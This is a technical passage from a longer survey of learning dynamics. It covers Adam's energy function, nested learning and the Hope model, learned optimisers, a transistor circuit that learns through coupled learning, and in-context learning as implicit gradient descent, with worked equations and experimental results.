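The energy argument can be extended to Adam. Write $a = 1 - \beta_1$ and $b = 1 - \beta_2$, treat each step as one unit of continuous time, and ignore the start-up correction and the tiny constant. Then

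$$E = L + \frac{\eta}{2a}\sum\frac{m^2}{\sqrt{s}}, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = -\eta\left(1 - \frac{b}{4a}\right)\sum\frac{m^2}{\sqrt{s}} - \frac{\eta b}{4a}\sum\frac{m^2g^2}{s^{3/2}},$$

where the sums run over the parameters. The energy never rises if $b \le 4a$. The common settings satisfy this easily, since $b/4a$ is 0.0025. In mechanical terms, each parameter has a mass proportional to $\sqrt{s}$, so parameters with large recent gradients are heavier and harder to move. A parameter that gets lighter could gain kinetic energy, but at these settings $s$ changes so slowly that friction removes energy much faster.

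This holds when the gradients are computed on the full data and the steps are small enough for the continuous approximation. At the edge of stability, the steps are too large for that approximation, and the averaged flows for Adam and RMSProp describe the path better.

### Momentum as a learner

In mechanics, velocity is simply part of the state. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, interpret it instead as the parameter of a second learning problem, whose data are the gradients. For the running average in Adam, the inner loss is

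$$\ell(m) = \tfrac12\|m - g\|^2.$$

The loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\|m - g\|^2$ measures how far the momentum $m$ is from the latest gradient $g$. Its gradient with respect to $m$ is $m - g$, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate $1 - \beta$ gives $\beta m + (1-\beta)g$, which is the usual momentum update. Training with momentum then has two levels. The inner level fits $m$ to the latest gradient, and the outer level uses $m$ to change the weights.

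Behrouz and colleagues describe the inner level as compressing past gradients, since one number per parameter has to represent the whole history. With $\beta = 0.9$, the last seven gradients supply just over half of the average and the last 44 supply 99%, so little of the earlier history survives. Behrouz and colleagues suggest that this loss contributes to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Once the gradients from an old task have faded from the average, nothing in the optimiser steers the network away from changes that would damage its performance on that task.

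Nested learning orders levels by update frequency, which is how many times a component changes for each data point. Faster components belong to inner levels. If two components change equally often but one needs the other's new value, the one supplying the value counts as faster. The weight update needs the new momentum, so momentum belongs to a level inside that of the weights. Adam's two averages share a level because neither depends on the other. Parts of the model fit the same scheme, including some attention layers that adapt to their input as they read it. On this basis, Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning* describes a model's architecture and its training rule as "fundamentally the same concepts" at different levels.

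The rewriting is correct, but it is available for every update. If a rule changes the stored numbers from $m$ to $m + \Delta$, then

$$m + \Delta = \arg\min_{z}\left[-\langle z, \Delta\rangle + \tfrac12\|z - m\|^2\right].$$

This is true even if $\Delta$ is random noise, so writing an update as an inner learning problem doesn't show that anything is learned. The metrics made to fit a learning rule had the same limitation.

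The same freedom weakens the claim that Adam is an optimal memory. Behrouz and colleagues look for the number $m$ that minimises the sum of $(m g_i - P)^2$ over past gradients $g_i$, where $P$ is a target that they choose. The answer is

$$m = \frac{P\sum g_i}{\sum g_i^2}.$$

If the past gradients are 3 and 4, the target $P = \sqrt{\sum g_i^2} = 5$ gives $7/5$, which has the form of Adam's step. The target $P = \sum g_i^2 = 25$ gives 7, the plain sum that momentum uses. So Adam is optimal only for a target chosen to produce it. Even then the match is approximate, because Adam decays past gradients at different rates in the numerator and the denominator, whereas this regression gives each past gradient the same weight in both.

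The idea has been more useful as a source of new designs. If momentum is a memory, one can try making it longer. Behrouz and colleagues did this in M3, an optimiser that adds a second, slowly updated average to a combination of Adam and Muon. They trained image transformers of 24 and 86 million parameters on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 11 million pictures. M3 reached a lower loss than Muon or AdamW, a common variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. On language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, they compared only training speed, and M3 was slower than Muon.

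### A model that changes its own learning rule

The main demonstration of nested learning is Hope, a language model with several small networks, called memories, that keep changing while the model processes text. For each token, the model produces a key and a value, then adjusts a content memory so that the key will retrieve something close to the value. In most earlier models of this type, fixed weights produce the key, the value and the learning rate for the adjustment. Hope modifies its own learning rule in the sense that it produces all three with further memories, which also change as it processes text, and each memory generates its own training target from the value.

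The second half of Hope is a chain of ordinary feedforward layers that update at different intervals. Information that a fast layer loses is meant to survive in a slower one.

Behrouz and colleagues trained Hope and ten other designs from scratch at two sizes. The 760-million-parameter models were trained on 30 billion tokens, and the 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion. Hope had the highest average accuracy on eight tests of language and common-sense reasoning at both sizes. In the table, Titans is an earlier memory-based model by three of the same researchers. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

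| Model | Accuracy, 760M | Accuracy, 1.3B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 50.1% | 53.4% | 17.9 |
| Titans | 51.7% | 56.8% | 15.6 |
| Hope | 52.3% | 58.0% | 14.4 |

Transformers stayed ahead on six tests of recalling details from the input, where the widest gap was 67.3% to 41.9%. Hope scored 100% on deciding whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones, where the transformer never scored above 46%. An LSTM, a much older kind of recurrent network, also scored 100%, but it is hard to train in parallel.

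"Nested Learning" tests continual learning with Llama 3 models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, converted so that their feedforward layers update at different rates. On three classification tasks in which new categories kept arriving, the converted models beat the originals and two specialised methods. In another test, models had to learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang one after the other from material in their input. An ordinary model lost most of what it had learned. Hope with three extra memory levels did nearly as well as the ordinary model did when it learned each language separately.

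Behrouz and colleagues also removed parts of Hope one at a time. Keeping the weights that produce the values fixed raised perplexity from 12.2 to 13.9, and removing the chain of slower layers raised it to 13.0. They conclude that every component helps, but the evidence is mixed for the memory that produces queries, which the model uses to look things up. Keeping it fixed lowered perplexity very slightly but also lowered accuracy on reasoning tests by 0.7 points.

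These experiments support particular design choices, especially layers that update at different rates. They don't test whether momentum is really a learner, and the results would be the same if we called it a running average. The theory may have helped the researchers think of Hope, but someone who rejected it could build the same model.

### What others found in 2026

Letting a model set its own learning rate can make it unstable. A memory with a single weight $M$ shows why. If $k$ is the key, $v$ the value, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\alpha$ the fraction of memory to retain, Hope's rule becomes

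$$M \leftarrow M\left[\alpha - \eta\,k\,(2k - v)\right].$$

With $k = 1$, $v = -2$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.5$, each token multiplies $M$ by −1.1. If these values stayed the same for 50 tokens, the memory would grow 117-fold. In the full model, the values come from memories that may also be growing, so the growth can accelerate.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *VisionHOPE*, which adapts the design to images. They limited the step size and proved that no memory can then grow in overall size as the model scans a picture. Without the main limit, training broke down early. Their 22-million-parameter version classified 82.3% of ImageNet-1K pictures correctly, compared with 81.7% when only the content memory could adapt. This is the most direct outside evidence that self-modification helps, but the gain is small.

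Google has not released code or weights for Hope, according to smallhours19, who built *HOPE*, an independent reproduction with 30.6 million parameters. The reproduction needed stabilising measures that Behrouz and colleagues don't mention. It learned to predict text and recall planted details, so the design can be built from its description. But it is about 40 times smaller than the largest Hope, which is too small to test the main comparisons.

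Behrouz and colleagues say they have not solved catastrophic forgetting. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) argues that Hope mainly strengthens what the model keeps recalling. It also argues that Hope's updates depend on the immediate context and so miss how new knowledge relates to old. The paper draws a comparison with people, who also consolidate memories during sleep.

A more basic criticism concerns the inner losses. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, studied two other designs, LaCT and ViTTT, in which a small network learns to match keys with values as the model runs. They reversed the sign of the inner update, so that each step made the match worse, and retrained the models from scratch. Perplexity on text improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19, and accuracy on images rose from 79.3% to 79.6%. When they instead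 gave a trained LaCT model extra inner steps, the inner loss fell but performance got worse.

The sign matters so little because the rest of the network can compensate. If the inner update adds a multiple of the value to the memory, reversing the update's sign has the same effect as reversing the sign of the weights that produce the value, which outer training can do. Liu and colleagues conclude that these layers mix information from earlier tokens and do not memorise pairs. They did not test Hope, whose memories follow a more complicated rule. Still, their experiments show that a layer can have a well-defined inner loss that does not improve. Training reliably lowers only the outer loss, which is measured on the model's predictions.

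### Optimisers that are trained

Momentum is a formula that people wrote by hand, and the inner learner is a way of interpreting it. A learned optimiser is a separate network that researchers train to produce good updates. This involves two actual learning processes, one that produces the optimiser and one in which the optimiser trains a model.

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, used a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers $h$ from one step to the next. The network receives only the gradient $g$ of a parameter $x$, and works separately on each parameter:

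$$h_{k+1} = F(h_k, g_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + w^\top h_{k+1}.$$

Momentum has the same form, with a single number for $h$ and a simple formula for $F$. In a learned optimiser, $h$ is much longer and training determines both $F$ and $w$. A separate optimiser was trained for each of four tasks, the largest of which was training a digit-recognition network with 82,250 parameters. Each learned optimiser achieved a lower average loss over the run than momentum, RMSProp and Adam, even though each of these had been tuned by trying 2,500 settings. Averaging over the run favours optimisers that make early progress, and on linear regression momentum did better late in training.

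To find out how the learned optimisers worked, they set the gradient to zero and searched for fixed points of $h$. Near a fixed point, $F$ is approximately linear, and its motion separates into independent modes:

$$v_j \leftarrow \beta_j v_j + \alpha_j\,g + \text{constant}.$$

Each mode is a momentum term. The size of its eigenvalue gives $\beta_j$, the fraction of the old value that the mode keeps. In the optimiser trained on a standard two-parameter test function with a curved valley, one mode dominated. Pushing $h$ along that mode shifted every update by a fixed amount, as a velocity does. Some learned optimisers had an eigenvalue that exactly matched the best hand-tuned momentum setting, and they performed no better than momentum.

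Training had also led the learned optimisers to use gradient clipping, a known technique that limits the effect of unusually large gradients. Their updates grew in proportion to the gradient when it was small and levelled off when it was large. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also found learning-rate schedules and new ways of adapting the learning rate in these optimisers.

This is a clear success for the dynamical description, since the recurrent network's code contains no line labelled "momentum". But it did not involve merging the optimiser with the model. Holding the gradient at zero was possible only because the optimiser is a separate system with a single input.

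### Why engineers keep the boundary

The experiments in *Nested Learning* also depend on being able to change the architecture and the optimiser separately. Behrouz and colleagues trained Hope and its from-scratch competitors with AdamW, tuning the learning rate for each model, so it was reasonable to credit the differences in results to the architectures. When they tested M3, they kept the image transformer the same and changed the optimiser.

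Architectures and optimisers are also easier to build and maintain when they are separate. Ten architectures and five optimisers require fifteen pieces of code, but merging each architecture with each optimiser would require fifty. An improvement to Adam's code becomes available to every model that uses it. After training, an engineer can delete Adam's averages, which make up two thirds of the stored numbers, without changing the model's predictions.

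The architecture and the optimiser do affect each other. Behrouz and colleagues point out that the architecture generates the gradients the optimiser uses, and that the same transformer can reach very different solutions under Adam and stochastic gradient descent. They recommend designing optimisers for particular architectures. That seems sensible, but it doesn't require giving up the boundary between the two. An engineer can choose two parts to suit each other and still replace one of them later. Their influence on each other is a reason to analyse them as one system, but not necessarily to merge them in the software.

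The case for merging is stronger for a system that never stops learning, because its optimiser's memory never becomes useless. Behrouz and colleagues warn that a model may learn less well if training resumes without its old momentum. Adam's averages do rebuild, but at very different speeds. At the common settings, the average gradient is 99% new after 44 steps, while the average squared gradient takes about 4,600.

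Hope contains both kinds of updating. AdamW is easy to remove after training, but the inner updates are not, because Hope uses the changing memories to compute its outputs and the rest of the network has learned to rely on them.

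## A transistor network that learns without a processor

Hope's inner updates, like those of every optimiser in the previous section, run on a digital processor. *Machine Learning Without a Processor* (Dillavou, Beyer and colleagues, 2023) describes an electronic circuit that learns without one. The circuit comes from physical learning, a field that seeks materials and devices that can adapt through their own physics. It has 32 adjustable connections, and each changes itself using only the voltages at its own ends. No component computes a gradient, but the network's errors shrink much as they would under gradient descent.

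### Two copies of one circuit

When someone applies voltages to a network of resistors, the voltages inside it adjust until the current into each junction equals the current out. With ordinary resistors, the network then loses as little power to heat as the applied voltages allow. We can treat the applied voltages as inputs and the voltage at another junction as the output. The conductances (the current each connection passes per volt) then act like the weights of a neural network.

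Dillavou and colleagues used transistors as adjustable resistors. A transistor's conductance depends on the voltage at a separate terminal, the gate. A capacitor at each of the network's 32 connections stores the gate voltage $G$, and these 32 voltages are the parameters.

They built the network twice. The "free" copy receives only the inputs. The "clamped" copy receives the same inputs, while extra circuitry holds its output at the correct answer or part of the way towards it. Each transistor has a twin in the other copy, and the twins share a capacitor, so the two copies always have the same parameters. Between the twins, a small circuit measures the voltage drops $V_F$ (free) and $V_C$ (clamped) and changes the gate voltage at the rate

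$$\frac{dG}{dt} \propto V_F^2 - V_C^2.$$

If the free copy gives the right answer, the two copies agree everywhere and learning stops. Such a device is usually called a contrastive local learning network, and its learning rule is called coupled learning.

A voltage divider, which has only two resistors, shows the rule at work. McGinnis, Li and Mori (2026), in *Coercivity and Local Convergence of Physical Learning in Linear Circuits*, write one step for an ordinary resistor of conductance $k$ as

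$$\Delta k = \frac{\tau}{\eta}\left(V_F^2 - V_C^2\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the learning rate and $\eta$ is the nudge, the fraction of the way from the free output to the target. Suppose two resistors of conductance 1 connect a 1 V input to ground. The output, taken between them, is 0.5 V. If the target is 0.25 V and $\eta = \tau = 0.1$, the clamped output is 0.475 V.

| Resistor | Free drop | Clamped drop | Change in conductance | New conductance |
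|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to output | 0.5 V | 0.525 V | −0.0256 | 0.974 |
| Output to ground | 0.5 V | 0.475 V | +0.0244 | 1.024 |

The output falls to $0.974/(0.974 + 1.024)$, or about 0.487 V. Further steps take it to 0.25 V, where the second conductance is three times the first.

### Why a local comparison lowers a global error

The target does not appear in the formula for $\Delta k$ and affects each resistor only through the voltages in the clamped copy. It is easiest to see why this is enough in equilibrium propagation, a closely related method that Scellier and Bengio introduced. This method nudges the output by injecting a current instead of fixing a voltage.

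Let $E = \tfrac12\sum_e k_eV_e^2$ be half the dissipated power, and let $L = \tfrac12(O - w)^2$ be the loss, where $O$ is the output voltage and $w$ the target. Injecting a current $\beta(w - O)$ at the output makes the voltages settle where $E + \beta L$ is lowest. Call this lowest value $F(k, \beta)$. At a minimum, small shifts in the voltages make no difference to first order, so we can differentiate $F$ as if the voltages were fixed:

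$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \beta} = L, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial k_e} = \tfrac12V_e^2.$$

Differentiating the first equation by $k_e$ must give the same result as differentiating the second by $\beta$. For a small nudge from $\beta = 0$, therefore,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial k_e} = \frac12\,\frac{d(V_e^2)}{d\beta} \approx \frac{V_C^2 - V_F^2}{2\beta}.$$

The left side is the gradient of the loss, which depends on the whole network, but the right side needs only two measurements at one resistor because the currents in the network replace backpropagation. Changing each conductance in proportion to $V_F^2 - V_C^2$ is therefore gradient descent, with an error that vanishes as the nudge shrinks.

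Coupled learning fixes a voltage instead, which is easier to build. For the divider, with $k_1$ next to the input, $k_2$ next to ground and $r = O - w$, a very small nudge gives

$$\frac{dk_1}{dt} = -2r\,(1 - O), \qquad \frac{dk_2}{dt} = 2r\,O.$$

This is the negative gradient of $L$ multiplied by $2(k_1 + k_2)$. The factor appears because moving the output by a given fraction of its error takes more current when the conductances are large. Because the factor varies, the rule fails the derivative test, so it is not the ordinary gradient of any function. It is still natural gradient descent, and the circuit determines the metric, so nobody has to fit one to the path afterwards.

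With several outputs, the factor becomes a matrix that mixes their errors. McGinnis and colleagues show that the change in a weighted version of the loss then has two terms. The first always lowers the weighted loss. The second can raise it, but is proportional to the cube of the error, so it has little effect near a solution.

In practice, nudges can't be tiny, because the difference between the copies would be too small to use. In the divider, a finite nudge subtracts an extra $\tau\eta r^2$ from both conductances, but this term is only 0.0006 in the worked example. Even with $\eta = 1$, which clamps the output at the target, the first step brings the output to 0.487 V. Dillavou and colleagues used $\eta = 0.5$ or 1 in their experiments.

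Transistors require another approximation. Their conductance depends on the voltages at their ends, so the network does not minimise power exactly. Dillavou and colleagues derive the learning rule by treating each transistor as an ordinary resistor near its present state, and they accept that a gate voltage may occasionally move the wrong way.

### Mean first, then slope, then curvature

The dependence on voltage also lets the network do more than a linear one. A transistor's conductance is roughly proportional to $G - 0.7 - \bar V$, where $\bar V$ is the average voltage at its two ends. The voltages in the network range from 0 to 0.45 V. Across that range, the conductance changes by about 10% when $G = 5$ V and tenfold when $G = 1.2$ V.

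The first test was XOR, in which the output should be zero when the two inputs are equal and a fixed nonzero value, here −0.087 V, when they differ. No linear network can do this, because its outputs for the two equal pairs of inputs must have the same sum as its outputs for the two unequal pairs, and XOR requires sums of 0 and −0.174 V. The transistor network learned the task in about five seconds.

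In the second test, the network learned to fit a curve through eight points. Dillavou and colleagues split the error into parts for the mean, slope and curvature of the output. The error in the mean disappeared within 0.04 seconds, as the connections between the output and two constant voltages changed. By 0.4 seconds the slope had improved, mainly because the output's connections to the input had become stronger relative to those to the constants. The curve then bent to fit the points, and by four seconds the network had solved the task. In the XOR task, the part of the error that depends on both inputs together was also the last to disappear.

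*Machines That Learn Like Physicists Think*, a popular account from the American Physical Society, compares this order to a Taylor expansion, which starts with a constant and adds a slope and then curvature. It suggests that distributed learning systems may generally behave this way. There is a more specific explanation in how the circuit works, though nobody seems to have tested it. Changing one connection to a constant voltage shifts every output at once, but bending the curve requires some gate voltages to fall far enough for the transistors to become strongly nonlinear.

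The order was also consistent across 29 curve-fitting tasks. These tasks all used the same wiring and starting gate voltages, and their curves all rose and then levelled off, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of task.

Once trained, the network produces its output within a few microseconds. Dillavou and colleagues estimate that each connection dissipates 10 to 20 picojoules in that time, not counting the hardware that applies the voltages. They estimate that a current AI chip uses about 1 picojoule per parameter and expect a faster, microfabricated version of their circuit to use less than that.

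Training uses much more energy than answering. Each connection's learning circuit draws about 100 milliwatts, so ten seconds of training on XOR uses about a joule per connection, as much energy as 100 billion answers. Engineers can switch these circuits off after training, but the capacitors that hold the gate voltages slowly lose their charge, so a practical version would probably need to store the voltages in digital memory.

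### A circuit that gets stuck

For circuits of ordinary resistors, McGinnis and colleagues prove that both methods shrink the error exponentially from any starting point close enough to a solution, provided a condition holds. For a circuit with a single output, the condition is that at least one resistor has a voltage drop in the free state and also responds to current injected at the output. The proof covers circuits with hidden junctions, which are neither inputs nor outputs, but it does not cover transistors or starting points far from a solution.

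They also give a circuit in which the condition fails. Junctions 2 and 4 each connect to both a 1 V input and ground, and junction 3 connects only to junctions 2 and 4. The output is $V_2 - 2V_3 + V_4$, which Kirchhoff's laws turn into a product:

$$O = (V_2 - V_4)\,\frac{k_{34} - k_{23}}{k_{34} + k_{23}}.$$

If all the conductances are equal, both factors are zero, and changing either one alone leaves the output at zero. The updates are then zero even if the target is not. The two-weight network gets stuck in the same way when both weights are zero. Two quantities must be zero at once for this to happen, so a typical training run should not reach these points.

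McGinnis and colleagues propose a third method, adjoint coupled learning, which holds the output at the target and treats the current needed to hold it there as the error. With small nudges, this is gradient flow on the squared current. When the target is nonzero, the method does move away from the stuck point, but only by shrinking $k_{23}$ and $k_{34}$ towards zero. The current and the method's loss fall throughout, but the free output stays at zero, so the circuit learns nothing.

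### Imperfect parts keep the network moving

In the divider, every pair of conductances with $k_2 = 3k_1$ gives the right output. The small-nudge rule keeps $k_1^2 + k_2^2$ constant, so training from equal conductances of 1 ends at about 0.447 and 1.342. But nothing holds the conductances at these values. If imperfect components add 0.01 per unit of time to each conductance, the output settles at 0.254 V instead of 0.25 V, and the conductances keep growing by about 0.004 and 0.012 per unit of time.

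Dillavou, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and embracing imperfection in physical learning networks*, found this kind of drift in the transistor network. They trained it on two tasks in turn, choosing pairs that a single set of gate voltages could satisfy. An ideal network would find such a setting and stop, but the real one kept cycling. During training on one task, the gate voltages drifted among settings that worked for that task, and performance on the other got worse. In a smaller network with two adjustable connections, the gate voltages entered the same cycle even when they started at a setting that satisfied both tasks.

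A model with a constant bias at each connection predicted the measured errors well, although every constant in it came from separate measurements. It predicted the exact shape of the cycles less well. The bias probably comes mainly from the chip that multiplies voltages in each update circuit. Its output is off by about 5 mV, enough to change a gate voltage by about 2 V per second. On a connection with a drop of 0.1 V, this bias outweighs the learning signal when the two copies differ by less than about 4 mV. Because the gate voltages cycle, the mismatch between the copies is not a Lyapunov function for the real device.

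Their remedy, overclamping, keeps the nudge at a constant size and shortens the learning step as the error shrinks. The learning signal stays large compared with the bias, and both have less time to act near a solution. They tested it by dividing eight points on a ring into two classes. Ordinary clamping got worse as the ring shrank, but overclamping made no classification errors. However, overclamping needs something outside the connections to time each step according to the error.

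### Finding the task in the circuit

Drift also makes a trained circuit harder to understand. In the curve-fitting task, Dillavou and colleagues could match early changes in particular connections to changes in the mean and slope. After about a second, many gate voltages had moved to extremes, and individual changes became hard to interpret.

The power landscape may be a better guide. It gives the power the network would dissipate at each possible set of internal voltages, with the inputs held fixed. For the trained divider, the lowest point is at an output of 0.25 V. In *Microscopic imprints of learned solutions in adaptive resistor networks* (2024), Guzman, Martins and colleagues studied this landscape in simulated networks of 300 junctions and ordinary resistors.

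One network learned to produce two outputs, each a weighted sum of two inputs, which involves four coefficients. After training, the loss curved steeply in four directions in the space of conductances and was almost flat in the rest. To find the resistors that matter most in those four directions, Guzman and colleagues calculated each resistor's susceptibility, which is the sum of the squared voltage drops across it when a unit of current is injected at each junction in turn. This calculation requires no knowledge of the task, yet the task generally depended most on the conductances of the resistors with high susceptibility.

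The conductances alone were much less informative. Networks that learned the same task from different starting points ended with very different conductances, and in most cases conductance did not correlate with susceptibility. But the highly susceptible resistors always conducted less well than their neighbours. Some formed walls that blocked current, and others lined corridors that directed it. For instance, one output was about equally far from both inputs but had to depend half as strongly on the second as on the first. A wall had formed between that output and the second input.

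Part of this pattern follows from the definition, because a poor conductor among good ones tends to have a large voltage drop. The location of the walls is more informative. The method assumes the landscape is close to a parabola, as it is for ordinary resistors, but a strongly nonlinear network may have several minima with different susceptibilities.

### What a passive circuit can compute

Some apparent successes of physical learning come from equipment outside the circuit. In 2022, Dillavou, Stern and colleagues used a network of ordinary resistors to classify iris flowers from four measurements. An external computer made the final decision by comparing the network's outputs with the average output for each species. Stuhlmüller and Dijkstra (2026), in *Physical Neural Networks Need Nonlinearity, Amplification, and Suppression for Learning*, applied the same kind of comparison directly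 to the measurements, with no network, and classified 97% correctly. When they added the best linear network they could find, the figure was 96%.

On a harder problem, separating two concentric circles of points, the comparison alone scored 53% and a linear network raised this to 61%. Simulated circuits with nonlinear junctions scored at least 99%, but they could also amplify and subtract signals. Stuhlmüller and Dijkstra conclude that general-purpose physical learning needs nonlinearity, amplification and subtraction. A passive circuit cannot amplify voltages because each junction's voltage is a weighted average of its neighbours' voltages, so it can never exceed the highest input.

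Stuhlmüller and Dijkstra do not discuss the transistor network, but it is also passive once trained. It can subtract, because its output can be the voltage difference between two junctions, but it can't amplify. Its XOR answer of 0.087 V was less than a fifth of the 0.45 V input. Feeding such answers into another network would probably require amplifiers in between, which would reduce the energy savings. Stuhlmüller and Dijkstra also warn that circuits like theirs may be difficult to train on the device itself.

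### What stays outside the network

The transistor network has no processor, but the experiment uses a microcontroller to choose the next example, apply the inputs to both copies, supply the target and turn learning on for 100 microseconds. The microcontroller then turns learning off while it changes the example, so that the gate voltages don't respond to the change. A separate analogue circuit calculates the clamped output. The researchers choose the task and the nudge, and they move wires by hand to change which junctions serve as inputs and outputs.

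None of this equipment calculates a gradient or adjusts a particular connection. It signals the connections directly only through a single on–off switch that they all share. In software, the training loop, rather than the optimiser, does most of what this equipment does.

The closest thing to an optimiser is the set of 32 update circuits. Engineers designed them to compute $V_F^2 - V_C^2$, and the network still gives answers when they are turned off. The updating part is therefore separable, although it is spread over the whole board. The two parts also differ in the way that Flint calls duality. Training can correct an altered gate voltage but not a faulty multiplier, which is why the bias persists.

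The two-part description obscures where the gradient comes from. No update circuit has enough information to compute it, because it depends on how the whole network responds to the nudge. The same transistors that compute the answer produce that response. Replacing them with components that do not minimise power, even approximately, could remove the guarantee that learning lowers the error, even if every update circuit stayed intact.

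### Systems that never settle

Many systems, including nerve cells and reacting chemicals, keep changing instead of settling at a minimum. *Contrastive learning in tunable dynamical systems* (Stern, Frim and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison of free and clamped copies to such systems by comparing the copies' whole paths through time. The local rule still applies, but the supervisor's task is much harder because an error now depends on what every part of the system did earlier. Following the exact gradient therefore means sending the error backwards in time.

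The system's own physics can produce the corrections needed for learning if the interactions are reciprocal (any two parts affect each other equally strongly) and the dynamics work equally well in reverse. Otherwise the supervisor has to calculate and impose a correction for every part at every moment, which soon becomes impractical as the system grows.

Stern and colleagues propose nudging only the outputs and letting the effect spread forwards. Like feedback alignment, this only approximates the gradient, but the system can still learn if the updates point in the right direction on average. They used this method to train five kinds of simulated system, including models of neurons, chemical reactions and competing species. In one test, an oscillator learned to follow another on the far side of a network of 30.

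Another test used 100 oscillators whose natural frequencies averaged about zero and trained them to run together at a frequency of 1. Reciprocal connections can't achieve this, because each pull on one oscillator comes with an equal and opposite pull on another, leaving the average frequency unchanged. With connections that could be stronger in one direction than the other, nearly all the oscillators reached the target frequency. But the supervisor nudged every oscillator, so the test doesn't show that nudging a few outputs would be enough. Stern and colleagues' proof that the updates follow the gradient covers only a simple task over short times, and they rely on simulations for everything else.

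## In-context learning: adaptation with fixed weights

The transistor network stores what it learns in the voltages on its capacitors, but a large language model can adapt to a task without changing any of its parameters. This is called in-context learning. For example, if a prompt lists several English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the model will probably give the French for that word. More examples usually help, although no optimiser is running. The only things that change are the activations, which are the numbers the model computes while it processes the prompt, and the adaptation is lost when the prompt is removed.

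One explanation is that the activations carry out gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. The evidence for this is good for small transformers trained on regression but much weaker for language models.

### One attention layer, one gradient step

Suppose a prompt gives the examples $(x, y) = (1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ and asks for the output when $x = 3$. Fit the model $y = wx$, starting from $w = 0$, with the loss

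$$L(w) = \tfrac12\left[(w - 2)^2 + (2w - 4)^2\right].$$

The gradient at zero is $-(1\cdot2 + 2\cdot4) = -10$. A step of size 0.2 takes $w$ to 2, so the prediction is 6. The same calculation can be bracketed in two ways:

$$0.2\,(2\cdot1 + 4\cdot2)\cdot3 \;=\; 0.2\,\left[2\cdot(1\cdot3) + 4\cdot(2\cdot3)\right] = 6.$$

On the left, we compute the weight and then apply it to the query. On the right, we multiply each example's input by the query, weight that example's output by the result, and add up the weighted outputs. An attention head does the same kind of sum. It computes a key and a value for each token, multiplies each key by the current token's query, and adds up the values weighted by the results. An attention layer can therefore get 6 without computing $w = 2$.

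Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, give weights that do this for any linear regression. Each token holds one example's input and output side by side. The key and query matrices pick out the input, and the value matrix computes the current error, $W_0x_i - y_i$, where $W_0$ is the starting weight. With a step of size $\eta$ on the summed loss, the layer adds

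$$\eta\sum_i (W_0x_i - y_i)\,(x_i\cdot x_j)$$

to the output entry of token $j$. This is exactly the change that one gradient step makes to the prediction at $x_j$, with the sign reversed. In the example the errors are −2 and −4, the products are 3 and 6, and the layer adds $0.2 \times (-30) = -6$. A final change of sign gives 6. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the examples, so they would call this a learning rate of 0.4.)

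The layer also replaces the output in each example token with the part that the fit has not yet explained. With a step of 0.1, the outputs 2 and 4 become 1 and 2, and the prediction for the query is 3. Adding layers works like training for longer. A second layer fits what is left and raises the prediction to 4.5, and a third raises it to 5.25.

The construction leaves out the softmax, the part of standard attention that turns the products into positive shares that add up to 1. With a softmax, the sum in the example would be a weighted average of 2 and 4, about 3.9, and the model would need further processing to reach 6.

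### Whether training finds these weights

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that a transformer that could run an algorithm might never learn to do so. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks, most often with ten inputs and ten examples. Its error matched that of one gradient step with the best learning rate. After a rescaling that doesn't affect the layer's output, its weights closely matched the construction. Averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer that worked just as well.

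The trained layer and gradient descent also failed in the same way, with errors that rose quickly on inputs larger than those in training. A fixed step size would cause this, because larger inputs increase the curvature of the loss and make the step overshoot.

*Context Collapse* (2026), a review, cites a proof that the best possible weights for such a layer perform one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix. When that matrix is positive-definite, the step is natural gradient descent with a metric that training fixes before any prompt is given.

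Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant of gradient descent that also shrinks the inputs at each step, most strongly in the directions where they vary most, which evens out the curvature of the loss. To match a five-layer transformer closely, they had to tune ten numbers. The match was good but less close with softmax attention. They expected their findings to explain only part of in-context learning.

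### Writing the context as a change of weights

In a transformer, each attention layer feeds into a small feedforward network. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that changing the weights of this network can have exactly the same effect as the context. Let $a$ be the attention layer's output for the query without the context, $a'$ its output with the context, and $W$ the network's first matrix. We want a change $\Delta W$ for which $(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa'$. One solution is

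$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2},$$

because $a^\top a = \|a\|^2$. This matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have. Of all the matrices that solve the equation, it has the smallest sum of squared entries.

In the regression example, let attention turn the query token $(3, 0)$ into $(3, 6)$, and suppose the network uses only the second entry, so $W = (0 \;\; 1)$. Then

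$$\Delta W = \frac{6\,(3 \;\; 0)}{9} = (2 \;\; 0).$$

The slope of 2, which the attention layer never computed, now appears as a weight. A query of 5 gives the same change. If we restore the softmax, however, the change is $(1.30 \;\; 0)$ for a query of 3 and $(3.46 \;\; 0)$ for a query of 1, so no single set of new weights represents the effect of the examples. Dherin and colleagues accept that the exact change generally depends on the query. They also fitted a single change to many queries in a one-layer regression transformer, and it was a good approximation for new queries.

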